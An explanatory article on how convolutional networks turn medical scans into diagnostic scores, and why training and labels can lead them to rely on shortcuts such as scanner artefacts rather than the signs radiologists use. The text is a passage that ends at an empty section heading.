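# Why neural networks that read medical images need not see what doctors see

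## How does a convolutional network turn a medical image into a diagnosis?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score, such as the estimated probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, but a training procedure derives the rules that lead from image to score from a large collection of images already labeled with a diagnosis. Researchers have built such networks for X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides and photographs of the skin.

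The network's answers often agree with those of a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans. Ordinary training does not require the network to use the same signs as the radiologist, though people tend to assume that it does use them. The reasons lie in the details of the calculation, which starts at the scanner's detector.

### The scan as a grid of numbers

An X-ray machine sends a beam of nearly uniform intensity through the body. Bone absorbs more of the beam than air does, so the beam comes out uneven. Verma and Indrajit explain in *Advent of digital radiography* (2008) that this pattern of transmitted intensity carries all the information about the body that the image can hold. A digital detector divides the pattern into small squares, called pixels, and stores one number for each. If the pixels are 200 micrometres wide, five fit across a millimetre. The stored numbers depend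 on the equipment as well as the patient. Verma and Indrajit list as a drawback of digital radiography that images from different manufacturers do not look alike.

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the body from many directions and calculates how strongly the tissue at each point absorbs them. It reports the result in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale with two fixed points, water at 0 and air at −1000. If μ stands for the absorption of the tissue, then

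$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, gives CT values of about −50 for fat, +25 for the brain's white matter, +40 for its grey matter and up to 1000 for bone. Even these values vary with the X-ray voltage, scanner design and image reconstruction software. Plain X-rays have no calibrated scale, as Wollek, Hyska and colleagues point out in *WindowNet* (2023).

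The number of bits per pixel determines how many different values each pixel can take: 256 for 8 bits, 4,096 for 12 and 65,536 for 16. CT images generally use 12 bits, enough for every whole number from −1024 to 3071, according to Radiopaedia's entry *Hounsfield unit*. X-ray files usually have 12 to 16 bits per pixel, but researchers commonly reduce this before training. *Pediatric radius torus fractures in x-rays*, for example, reports converting 12-bit and 16-bit files of children's wrists to 8 bits. An even conversion from 12 bits to 8 merges each group of 16 neighbouring greys into one.

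Images in large public collections have often already lost some detail. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) prepared 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital for *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. For each image, they subtracted the lowest pixel value, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 255, then shifted the values so that each of the 256 greys occurred about equally often, which raises the contrast. They saved the images as JPEGs, a format that discards some detail to make files smaller.

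Images also shrink in width and height. The X-rays in that hospital's collection average about 2500 by 3500 pixels, while networks commonly train on 224 by 224, according to *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023). That leaves about one pixel for every 174 in the original. A lung nodule, a small growth that may be an early cancer, is roughly 74 pixels across in a 1024 by 1024 image and 16 across in the small one. Images are shrunk mainly to reduce the computation needed. *MetaChest*, a study of chest X-ray classification, notes that such sizes are adequate for telling cars from dogs, but that the shadows distinguishing one lung disease from another are often extremely subtle. So a network may never receive some of the detail a radiologist relies on.

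### From pixels to a score

The operation that gives these networks their name, convolution, compares a small patch of the image with a small grid of numbers called a filter or kernel. *Prospects and challenges of deep learning in gynecologic malignancies*, a medical review, gives the formula for an image I and a kernel K of height k<sub>h</sub> and width k<sub>w</sub>:

$$(I * K)(i,j) = \sum_{m=0}^{k_h-1} \sum_{n=0}^{k_w-1} I(i+m,\, j+n) \cdot K(m,n)$$

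The network multiplies each pixel in the patch by the number at the same place in the filter and adds up the products. Here is a patch where a dark area meets a brighter one, with a filter beside it.

$$
\text{patch} = \begin{pmatrix}10&10&50\\10&10&50\\10&10&50\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{filter} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Each row gives (10 × −1) + (10 × 0) + (50 × 1) = 40, and the three rows together give 120. A patch of uniform grey gives 0, whatever its shade. This filter therefore produces a high number wherever the image changes from dark to bright, left to right. The mirror image of the patch gives −120, and most networks replace negative results with zero after a convolution.

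The calculation has no minimum contrast. A patch with rows of 200, 200, 201 gives 3, and later layers can multiply that 3 by a large number if training has given them large weights.

The program slides the filter over the whole image and records the result at each position in a grid called a feature map. A 2025 lesson from the Carpentries Incubator, a collection of open computing courses, builds a small network to detect pleural effusion, an excess of fluid between the membranes that line the lungs. The network takes a chest X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels, and the eight filters in its first layer produce eight feature maps. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block, so a block containing 1, 3, 5 and 6 becomes 6. This shrinks the maps to 128 by 128 and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in the position of a pattern.

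The second layer's filters take all eight maps as input, so they respond to combinations of the first layer's patterns. Each later layer does the same with the maps before it. Because pooling keeps shrinking the maps, each number depends on a wider area of the original X-ray, from 8 by 8 pixels in the second layer to 18 by 18 in the third and the entire image in the seventh and last. Early layers typically pick out edges and textures and later ones larger shapes, but nothing in the design makes any map correspond to something medicine has a name for.

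The last convolutional layer produces fifty maps. The network averages each map into one number, passes the fifty averages through further weighted sums, and converts the final sum into a score between 0 and 1. To get a yes-or-no answer, the user picks a cut-off, often 0.5.

### How labelled examples set the weights

The numbers in the filters and in the weighted sums are the network's weights. The lesson's network has 54,627 of them, and networks designed for practical use have far more. In the simplest case the weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. The program runs a batch of 16 X-rays through the network and compares each score with the label, which is 1 for effusion and 0 for normal. It combines the differences into a single number, the error. It then works out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly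 to lower it. It repeats this with the next batch until it has gone through all 505 training images ten times.

Many medical networks start with weights already trained on everyday photographs. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports that starting with such weights gave better results than starting with random ones when the networks were trained on about 8,500 chest X-rays.

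In an upright patient, the fluid of an effusion gathers at the bottom of the chest, and doctors are trained to look for it there. The label is a single digit for the whole image, so it doesn't include the fluid's location. During training, any change to the weights that brings the network's scores closer to the labels counts as an improvement.

In large image collections, the labels are themselves approximate. Johnson and colleagues labelled 377,110 images by running two programs over the radiologists' written reports instead of asking doctors to label the images afresh. The programs searched for mentions of 14 findings and for words of denial or doubt. For pneumonia, they marked 15,769 studies in the training set as positive and 17,789 as uncertain. A network trained on such labels learns to predict what software extracted from a report, which usually, but not always, matches whether the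 patient has the disease.

### What AUC and external validation measure

Researchers test a trained network on images that were not used to train it. The lesson's network classified 80 per cent of its 105 test images correctly. Accuracy depends on the cut-off and can be misleading when a disease is rare, because a network that labelled every image "healthy" would be right nearly every time.

Most studies therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It equals the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three patients with a disease receive scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy people receive 0.5 and 0.2. The patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

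In the *WindowNet* experiments, Wollek and colleagues trained one network design on 8-bit and 12-bit versions of the same chest X-rays. The mean AUC over 14 findings was 0.759 with the 8-bit images and 0.772 with the 12-bit images. This means that, given pairs of one image with a finding and one without, the network ranked about 13 more pairs in every thousand correctly with the extra greys. The finer greys plausibly gave this small gain, since AUC rose for 12 of the 14 findings, but the margins of error for each finding overlap and all the images came from one hospital.

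The best network in *Automated abnormality classification* separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.98, on a par with radiologists, but the test images came from the same institution as the training images. Both sets would have contained patterns specific to that institution's machines or routines, and the network could have used them to classify the images. External validation means testing a network on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the network relied on something specific to the training institution, though a different mix of patients can also lower the score.

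### Features, and what accuracy does not reveal about them

A feature is any pattern in the image that a network detects and that affects its output, whether or not people have a name for it. Some features coincide with signs that doctors use, such as the shadow of fluid at the base of a lung, but others don't.

A network may respond to a pattern that a person can't detect on a normal display. The differences in brightness might be too small for the eye. Under the best conditions, people can distinguish 700 to 900 shades of grey, according to research cited by Wollek and colleagues, while a 12-bit file can hold 4,096. The pattern might also be spread thinly across the image. When a network averages a whole feature map into one number, faint responses at thousands of points add up, so a pattern too weak to notice at any one point can still change the network's score.

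Alternatively, a person can detect the pattern but does not use it for the diagnosis, which makes it an unused feature. When Johnson and colleagues checked 6,900 of their X-rays for leftover personal details, the reviewers found lettering that the equipment had added to the images, such as "MICU", for medical intensive care unit. Radiologists can read those letters but would not take them for a sign of fluid in the chest. Patients in intensive care are sicker than most, however, so the letters may well help predict the label. They would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without a dependable link to the disease.

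Whether a doctor can see a pattern doesn't determine whether it is related to disease. Illness may cause features that doctors can't see, as well as visible ones that medicine has never used.

Interpretability research tries to identify which features produced a given output. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) observes that measures such as accuracy give only partial information about how a model will perform in real use. For example, if every patient with an effusion in a test set was in intensive care and nobody else was, a network that measures the fluid and one that detects the letters "MICU" printed on the image would both have an AUC of exactly 1. External validation would expose the second network only at a hospital that doesn't print those letters.

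Something similar may have happened in a study of image resolution by Wollek and colleagues. They trained one network design at five image sizes on part of a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, keeping the rest for validation and testing. At 64 by 64 pixels, where a typical nodule is less than five pixels wide, the mean AUC over 14 findings was 0.775, compared with 0.842 at 1024 by 1024. For nodules alone, it was 0.761 at the common size of 256 by 256. The researchers then produced heatmaps, which mark the image regions credited with an output, and compared them with boxes drawn around the disease. At 256 by 256 and below, none of the nodule heatmaps reached the one-tenth overlap with its box needed to count as a match. The researchers think the missing detail forced the network to rely on spurious features.

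That goes slightly beyond the evidence. Only 18 test images had a box around a nodule, small images produce coarse heatmaps that almost inevitably fail such a test, and heatmaps have other weaknesses. Nobody identified the features the network used instead. The results for enlarged hearts are perhaps more informative. The AUC hardly changed between 256 by 256 and 1024 by 1024 pixels (0.906 and 0.908), but the share of heatmaps that matched the box fell from 96 to 54 per cent. At the larger size, the heatmaps marked only parts of the heart. If the heatmaps are even roughly right, two networks with nearly the same AUC used different parts of the image.

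### Convolutional networks and their rivals in 2026

Since about 2021 many researchers have turned to vision transformers. These cut the image into square patches and relate every patch to every other in a step called self-attention, whereas a convolution relates only neighbouring pixels. This helps with diseases whose signs lie far apart or spread across the lungs, according to *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026). It also takes a lot of computation. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and doubling the image's width and height multiplies the number of pairs of patches by sixteen.

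Transformers also need more training examples, because their design has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reviews comparisons in which compact transformers perform worse than convolutional networks on small and medium-sized medical datasets. Pretraining can reverse this result. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a transformer pretrained on a very large set of photographs beat a standard convolutional network by 1 to 4 per cent on several medical tasks. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) concludes that transformers have not replaced convolutional networks in clinical practice for outlining organs and tumours before radiotherapy.

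Using a transformer instead of a convolutional network has less effect than one might expect on which features the network uses. A transformer that learns to diagnose from labelled scans receives the same pixels and one-digit labels, and its training reinforces any pattern that predicts those labels, whether or not a doctor can see it. Its AUC shows just as little about which patterns it uses. Large pretrained models learn most of their features earlier, from huge collections of images and often text, but adapting them to a diagnosis with labelled scans again reinforces whatever predicts the label. Arguments based on small local filters, such as those about a preference for fine texture, do not automatically apply to transformers, nor do heatmap methods that use convolutional feature maps.

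## Why do people expect a network to look at what a doctor looks at?

People have good reasons to expect a network to look at what a doctor looks at. Engineers modelled the layers of convolutional networks on the brain's visual system, and neuroscientists have since used such networks to predict how neurons respond to pictures. Doctors also supply the labels the networks learn from, directly or through their written reports. And it seems natural that a network would detect fluid in the chest from the fluid's shadow, because that is how fluid appears on an X-ray. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on everyday photographs, for which data on human vision are plentiful, so the results may not apply to scans.

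### A design modelled on the visual cortex

Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, fired when an edge appeared at a particular angle and position, while others, the complex cells, fired for the same angle over a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells build their responses from those of simple cells. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the ideas behind modern networks to this proposal. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima turned the proposal into a program, the neocognitron, which alternated layers that detect patterns with layers that tolerate shifts in position, two jobs still done by convolution and max pooling.

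Training on photographs also makes many of a network's first-layer filters resemble neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that detect edges at various angles, although nobody designed the filters that way.

Networks match human vision less closely than their filters suggest. *MAME*, a study of physically different images that look the same to an observer, found that people and convolutional networks agreed on high-level features but not in low-level processing, where their shared ancestry would predict the closest match. One reason may be that the first-layer filters of ResNet50, a widely used network, are only 7 pixels wide and miss gradual changes in brightness. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared networks with electrical responses recorded from people's scalps. A simple description of the edges in each image matched those responses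 about as well as most of the trained networks did, but it largely captured a different part of the responses. The networks' similarity to the brain was therefore mostly due to something other than edges.

Convolutional networks were inspired by the visual cortex and share a type of operation with it, but their filters are not limited to edges that people can see. Convolution has no minimum contrast, so a network can respond to differences too faint for the eye to register.

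### Networks that predict neurons

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) reported stronger evidence of a likeness in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The monkeys viewed 5,760 images of computer-generated objects, such as cars, chairs and faces, against unrelated natural scenes. For each site, they found the weighted sum of a network's outputs that best fitted the site's responses to some of the images, then used it to predict its responses to the others.

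They did this for thousands of networks, and those that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.78 among networks the researchers had optimised for recognition. The best network predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance, which is the variation in a neuron's responses that remains after allowing for noise. That was nearly twice as much as the best earlier models, and the researchers hadn't used neural data to build the network. It also predicted the responses better than a hypothetical model given the correct category of every image, so its likeness to the neurons went beyond arriving at the same answers.

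Later research, which *STSBench* summarises, found that early layers best predict V1, while later layers best predict IT and V4, which feeds into IT. The network and the brain seem to share a sequence of steps, but the order of the layers is weak evidence that they work in the same way. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human brain activity and found that they could learn to predict it without such a hierarchy.

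This kind of prediction also tests only whether a network contains the information a neuron responds to. A network could do well on that test and still compute thousands of other patterns that no neuron responds to, any of which might affect its output.

### Does one task have one good solution?

If a task has one good solution, any system that learns to do it well should use the same features. Vision scientists differ on how far this applies to vision. In Harvard Medicine's *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own*, the psychologist Talia Konkle says that networks and human vision seem to share deep principles. Gabriel Kreiman, who studies both, says "there isn't one unique solution to vision" and points to the variety of eyes in nature.

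Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested the idea in the opposite direction, by predicting network output from brain activity. They used brain scans of eight people who had all viewed the same 872 photographs. They split the output of each network layer into dimensions, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation across images, and measured how well each dimension could be predicted from other networks and from the brain activity.

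One experiment compared 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Most of their 36,596 dimensions were specific to one network and matched little in the brain data. A small set appeared in all the networks, and brain activity predicted these well. Networks with different designs or tasks showed a similar pattern. Keeping fewer than ten of the most widely shared dimensions preserved most of a network's measured similarity to the brain.

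Konkle and Kreiman could both be right. Networks learn a common core, but even nearly identical networks differ in much of the rest. Counting dimensions probably exaggerates the differences, since many of the unshared dimensions vary little from image to image and some may be left over from the random starting weights. Chen and Bonner didn't measure how much each dimension contributes to a network's answers. Still, a high similarity score can come from a small part of what a network computes.

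### Words such as "sees" and "attends"

Everyday language makes it easy to adopt this expectation without noticing. A radiologist who sees a nodule has noticed a roundish shadow on the image. Saying that a network "sees" a nodule suggests that it noticed the shadow too, but all anyone has observed is that it gave a high score. The word "attention" has a similar effect. In a vision transformer, it refers to a calculation that assigns weights to patches of the image, and the patches with the largest weights need not be where a person would look.

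In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research*, Brandon Hill, a machine-learning researcher at Dartmouth Hitchcock, says we want to assume that a network sees what people see, or what "a human would see if we only had just better vision". He and his colleagues had trained a network to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays. The second, more tempting version of the assumption accepts that the network may detect things people can't, but still assumes that those things are in the patient's body. Hill warns that they need not be. The verb "see" is hard to avoid, and Hill himself goes on to say that AI "can see things humans can't".

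Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, argues that such words make doctors less critical of software. He calls the habit of crediting programs with human powers of thought "logimorphism". His article is an opinion piece, and the psychology he cites is about how language influences thinking in general. It's plausible that doctors would question a network more readily if people described it as computing a score, but showing this would take an experiment.

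### Have more accurate networks become more like people?

Two observers who each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly must agree on at least 80, even if they never get the same picture wrong. When both are accurate, their agreement is little help in working out how they reached their answers. Researchers therefore also compare the errors that networks and people make and the image regions that affect their answers. They compare networks with monkeys using the responses of neurons.

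The trend that Yamins and colleagues found in predicting neural responses has reversed. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) plotted how well networks predict IT neurons against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Prediction improved until accuracy reached about 70 per cent, where networks explained roughly half the variance in the neurons' responses, and then declined. In a second comparison, a 2023 network that recognised objects better than people did matched the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

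An earlier study offers a possible reason. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks with maps of which parts of a picture made IT neurons fire. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that often accompany faces. In highly accurate networks, even the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. The recordings came from only two monkeys, each shown 14 images, and from brain areas chosen because they respond to faces. The scalp-recording study gives independent but weaker support. In its few matched comparisons, larger networks resembled the brain no more closely than smaller ones.

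*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used an online game called ClickMe, in which players marked the parts of a photograph that they thought would help a partner recognise the object. They tended to choose an animal's face or the working part of a tool. The paper compared maps of these choices with gradient maps from 84 networks, which show how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output. It scored each match as a rank correlation, divided by the correlation between different groups of players. The highest score was 38 per cent. The most accurate network, which classified 85.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, scored 22 per cent, the same as a network with an accuracy of 63 per cent.

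Those scores are low. Half the networks matched the map for an individual photograph no better than the average of all the players' maps did, and that average is mostly a blob in the middle. But gradient maps are an imperfect guide to what a network uses, and a noisy map would lower the score of even a network that used exactly the right regions. In the 2025 comparison, Linsley and colleagues found the closest match in a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images. Such training also tends to make gradient maps less noisy, which may explain part of that network's lead.

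Networks seem more like people when judged by their errors. Linsley and colleagues cite research in which more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes, even as the image regions important to them diverged from those important to people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared errors on photographs distorted by blurring, reduced contrast and other changes. When the distortion was mild, two people tended to fail on the same pictures more often than a person and a network did. But when a person and a network both failed, several networks gave the same wrong answer as the person nearly as often as a second person would have. Networks trained on images and text together were the most consistently human-like.

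A network and a person may also react differently to the same change in an image. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered objects with stripes that were black, the colour of the object or the colour of the surrounding scene. People's accuracy fell from 93.0 per cent without stripes to 87.4 per cent with black ones and 85.5 per cent with scene-coloured ones. Older convolutional networks instead did worst with black stripes. The comparison is rough, because the people judged whether two pictures showed the same kind of object while the networks chose among 1,000 categories.

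Whether networks are becoming more like humans thus depends on the measure. The evidence that they are becoming less like us, both in their neural responses and in the image regions they rely on, comes largely from one group of researchers. Linsley and Serre co-wrote all three papers. But none of the measures supports the expectation that greater accuracy will bring a network's features closer to ours.

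### Training on human judgements

Fel and colleagues also tried to make networks use the regions that people use. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the error that training reduces. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the new error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\rVert_2$$

Here g is the network's gradient map and φ the map from human players. P<sub>i</sub> produces successively coarser versions of each map, z puts both on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only values above the average. The number λ sets how much a mismatch counts compared with a wrong label.

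The four network designs trained this way on ImageNet matched the human maps better than ordinary versions of the same designs, and were more accurate. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues found that harmonized networks predicted the responses of monkey neurons better than any of the 135 other networks. So a network can recognise objects well with more human-like features, but training on labels alone had not produced those features.

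*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of likeness. People looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. A network computes numbers for each picture, and its odd one out is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar numbers. The researchers adjusted one large network to fit a collection of human choices, used it to generate choices for many more sets of photographs, and trained other networks on those choices.

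The gain was largest for pictures from broadly different categories. Before this training, the networks matched the majority human choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Afterwards they matched it 66 to 69 per cent of the time. This was above the 62 per cent agreement among people, which is possible because a majority choice varies less than any one person's. One original network had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and the training moved them closer to other animals. The networks also became better at classifying images from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 comparisons.

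These results concern which pictures a network treats as similar, and don't establish which parts of a picture it uses to do so. A network could learn to group lizards with fish, as people do, and still recognise a lizard partly from the rock it sits on.

### From photographs to scans

The brain comparisons are the hardest to carry over to medicine. The monkeys and people in those studies looked at objects and scenes, whereas a radiologist spends years learning to interpret grey images that look like neither. The core of shared dimensions also came from photographs. If it reflects regularities of the everyday visual world, a network trained only on X-rays is less likely to develop it, though one first trained on photographs would probably retain some of it.

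Doctors' labels are a better reason to expect some overlap. When a radiologist diagnoses an effusion from its shadow, the shadow predicts the label almost by definition, so training tends to reinforce filters that respond to it. It's reasonable to expect a network to make some use of a large, high-contrast sign that appears in nearly every positive case. There is less reason to expect this for a faint or variable sign, because something else in the image may predict the label just as well. A network that uses the obvious sign may also use other features.

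Some networks predict things that no doctor could have labelled from the image. Michael Lu, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, helped develop one that uses a chest X-ray to estimate a person's risk of lung cancer years later. He doubts that it is superhuman and told Harvard Medicine, "There's nothing on the images that a human couldn't see." Linsley and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar strategies of accurate networks may be especially valuable in biomedical imaging, though they did not test scans. We can't tell from a network's accuracy alone which view is right for it.

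## What decides which features a network learns?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a single number, its average error over the training images:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an image, y<sub>i</sub> is its label (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), w stands for the weights, and f<sub>w</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the network's score. The loss ℓ measures how far the score is from the label. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the usual choice is cross-entropy. If p is the score, then

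$$\ell(p, y) = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

For an ill patient, a score of 0.6 costs 0.51, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.99 costs 0.01.

The image affects this formula only through the score, so two networks that give every patient the same score have the same loss, whatever features they use. No term represents what a person can see or the doctor's reasons for the label, and neither does the one many programs add to keep the weights small. Making a network favour certain parts of the image requires an extra term, such as the neural harmonizer's penalty. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a term to steer a network towards the lungs.

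### A lesion sign and a scanner pattern

Suppose half the patients in a training set are ill. A visible sign of a lesion appears in 90 per cent of the ill patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, so it agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the images. A faint pattern from one of the hospital's scanners agrees with the label in 95 per cent, perhaps because the sickest patients mostly go to that scanner. Among patients with the same label, the sign and the pattern occur independently.

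Seeing the lesion sign multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its absence divides them by 9. For the scanner pattern the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted sum, which is the kind of calculation a network's last layer performs:

$$\ln(\text{odds of illness}) = 2.20\, s_{\text{lesion}} + 2.94\, s_{\text{scanner}}$$

Each s is +1 if its feature is present and −1 if it is absent. The weights ln 9 and ln 19 minimize the expected loss and give four possible scores.

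| Lesion sign | Scanner pattern | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 5.14 | 0.994 |
| absent | present | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| present | absent | −0.75 | 0.32 |
| absent | absent | −5.14 | 0.006 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network's answer always follows the scanner pattern. The pattern and the lesion sign disagree in 14 per cent of the training images. The pattern is right in 9.5 per cent of all training images and the lesion sign in the other 4.5 per cent, so following the pattern gives more correct answers when the two disagree. The network's accuracy is 95 per cent.

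At another hospital, where the pattern occurs at random, the same network is right half the time, whereas the lesion sign alone would have given 90 per cent accuracy. The failure looks milder when measured by AUC, which falls from 0.99 to 0.70. This is because the network still gives higher scores to people with a lesion, both among patients who have the pattern and among those who don't.

The network therefore uses the lesion sign, even though the sign never changes a yes-or-no answer. Adding the sign to the scanner pattern lowers the expected loss from 0.199 to 0.119. A shortcut can also affect the output when it is the weaker predictor. If the pattern agreed with the label in only 85 per cent of images, its best weight would be 1.73. The lesion sign would then determine the answer whenever the two features disagreed, but the pattern would still shift every score. The pattern's best weight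 would be zero only if it agreed with the label exactly half the time.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether a doctor can see either feature. It assumes that the network can compute both features equally easily and that training finds the best weights, but real training guarantees neither.

### When several solutions fit equally well

Now suppose that the lesion sign and the scanner pattern occur in exactly the same training patients, and that both agree with the label in 90 per cent of images. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights, and is lowest when that sum is 2.20. A network could put the full 2.20 on the lesion sign, the full 2.20 on the scanner pattern, or 1.10 on each. The scores and the loss would be identical, and the difference would show only at a hospital where some images have one feature without the other.

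D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on images like the training ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* contrasts this with a structural conflict, in which a network has to use a misleading feature to be the most accurate on the training data. The scanner pattern that agrees with the label in 95 per cent of images creates such a conflict. Retraining would reproduce the same fault, whereas an underspecified procedure may produce a different fault each time.

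Researchers trained ten copies of the same network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. All ten started with the same weights, pretrained on everyday photographs, and only the random numbers used in training differed. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Small samples make scores vary, and the unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. But a test that allowed for the sample sizes still gave a probability of 0.007 that chance would produce so large a difference.

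The researchers also compared how well the scores of two copies matched the actual frequency of disease. The results for the two copies were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but only one type had variation that was hard to explain by chance.

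In a larger experiment, fifty copies of ResNet50 classified ordinary ImageNet photographs with a mean accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Something in the copies differed, even though they had the same design and were trained on the same images and labels. These experiments don't identify the features that the copies used. A hospital that picks the copy with the highest test AUC is choosing almost at random in terms of how well it will work with an unfamiliar camera.

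### Ease of learning

When several features fit the training data, which ones a network learns depends on how easily training finds each one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the stars were bigger) or location. It learned location, which was a shortcut, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

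Geirhos and colleagues name four things that influence whether a network learns a shortcut: its architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights. The star-and-moon network gave every pixel its own weight, which made location easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so location is harder for it to use.

The effect of the loss is easiest to follow in a model that just weights the features and adds them up. After each image, training changes the weight of feature j in proportion to

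$$(y - p)\, x_j$$

where y − p is the gap between label and score and x<sub>j</sub> is the strength of the feature in that image. Once one feature has brought most scores close to their labels, the gap is small and there is little left to drive the learning of another. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They compare this with an effect that psychologists call blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a new signal predicts the food just as well.

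The factor x<sub>j</sub> makes the model learn high-contrast features faster at first. If the model's inputs are pixels, a pattern's contribution to the score initially grows at a rate proportional to the number of pixels it covers times the square of its contrast. A pattern with the same area but a tenth of the contrast therefore grows a hundred times more slowly. A larger area can make up for lower contrast. For example, a nodule 16 pixels across fits in a square that takes up 1/196 of a 224 by 224 image. A pattern that covered the whole image and predicted the label equally well would need only a fourteenth of the square's contrast to be learned at the same speed. Real networks have many layers and their training is less predictable, but the calculation shows why faintness alone does not stop a network from learning a pattern.

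This step-by-step training tends to arrive at simple functions first, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Geirhos and colleagues write that large adjustments at each step favour simple patterns shared by many images, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns or memorise individual images. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features instead of those that make up the object whenever the easy ones are enough to classify the images correctly.

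"Simple" here means simple to calculate. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks whose answers depended on a single pixel, which is about as simple as a feature can be, though a person would probably overlook it. The claim by Geirhos and colleagues that networks always learn the easiest solution also risks becoming circular, because it can't be wrong if the only evidence that a solution is easy is that a network learned it. To predict which features a network will learn from X-rays, researchers would need a measure of ease that doesn't depend on the outcome. Geirhos and colleagues say that strong claims about how training method and architecture interact are possible only for simple cases.

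### Changing the training images

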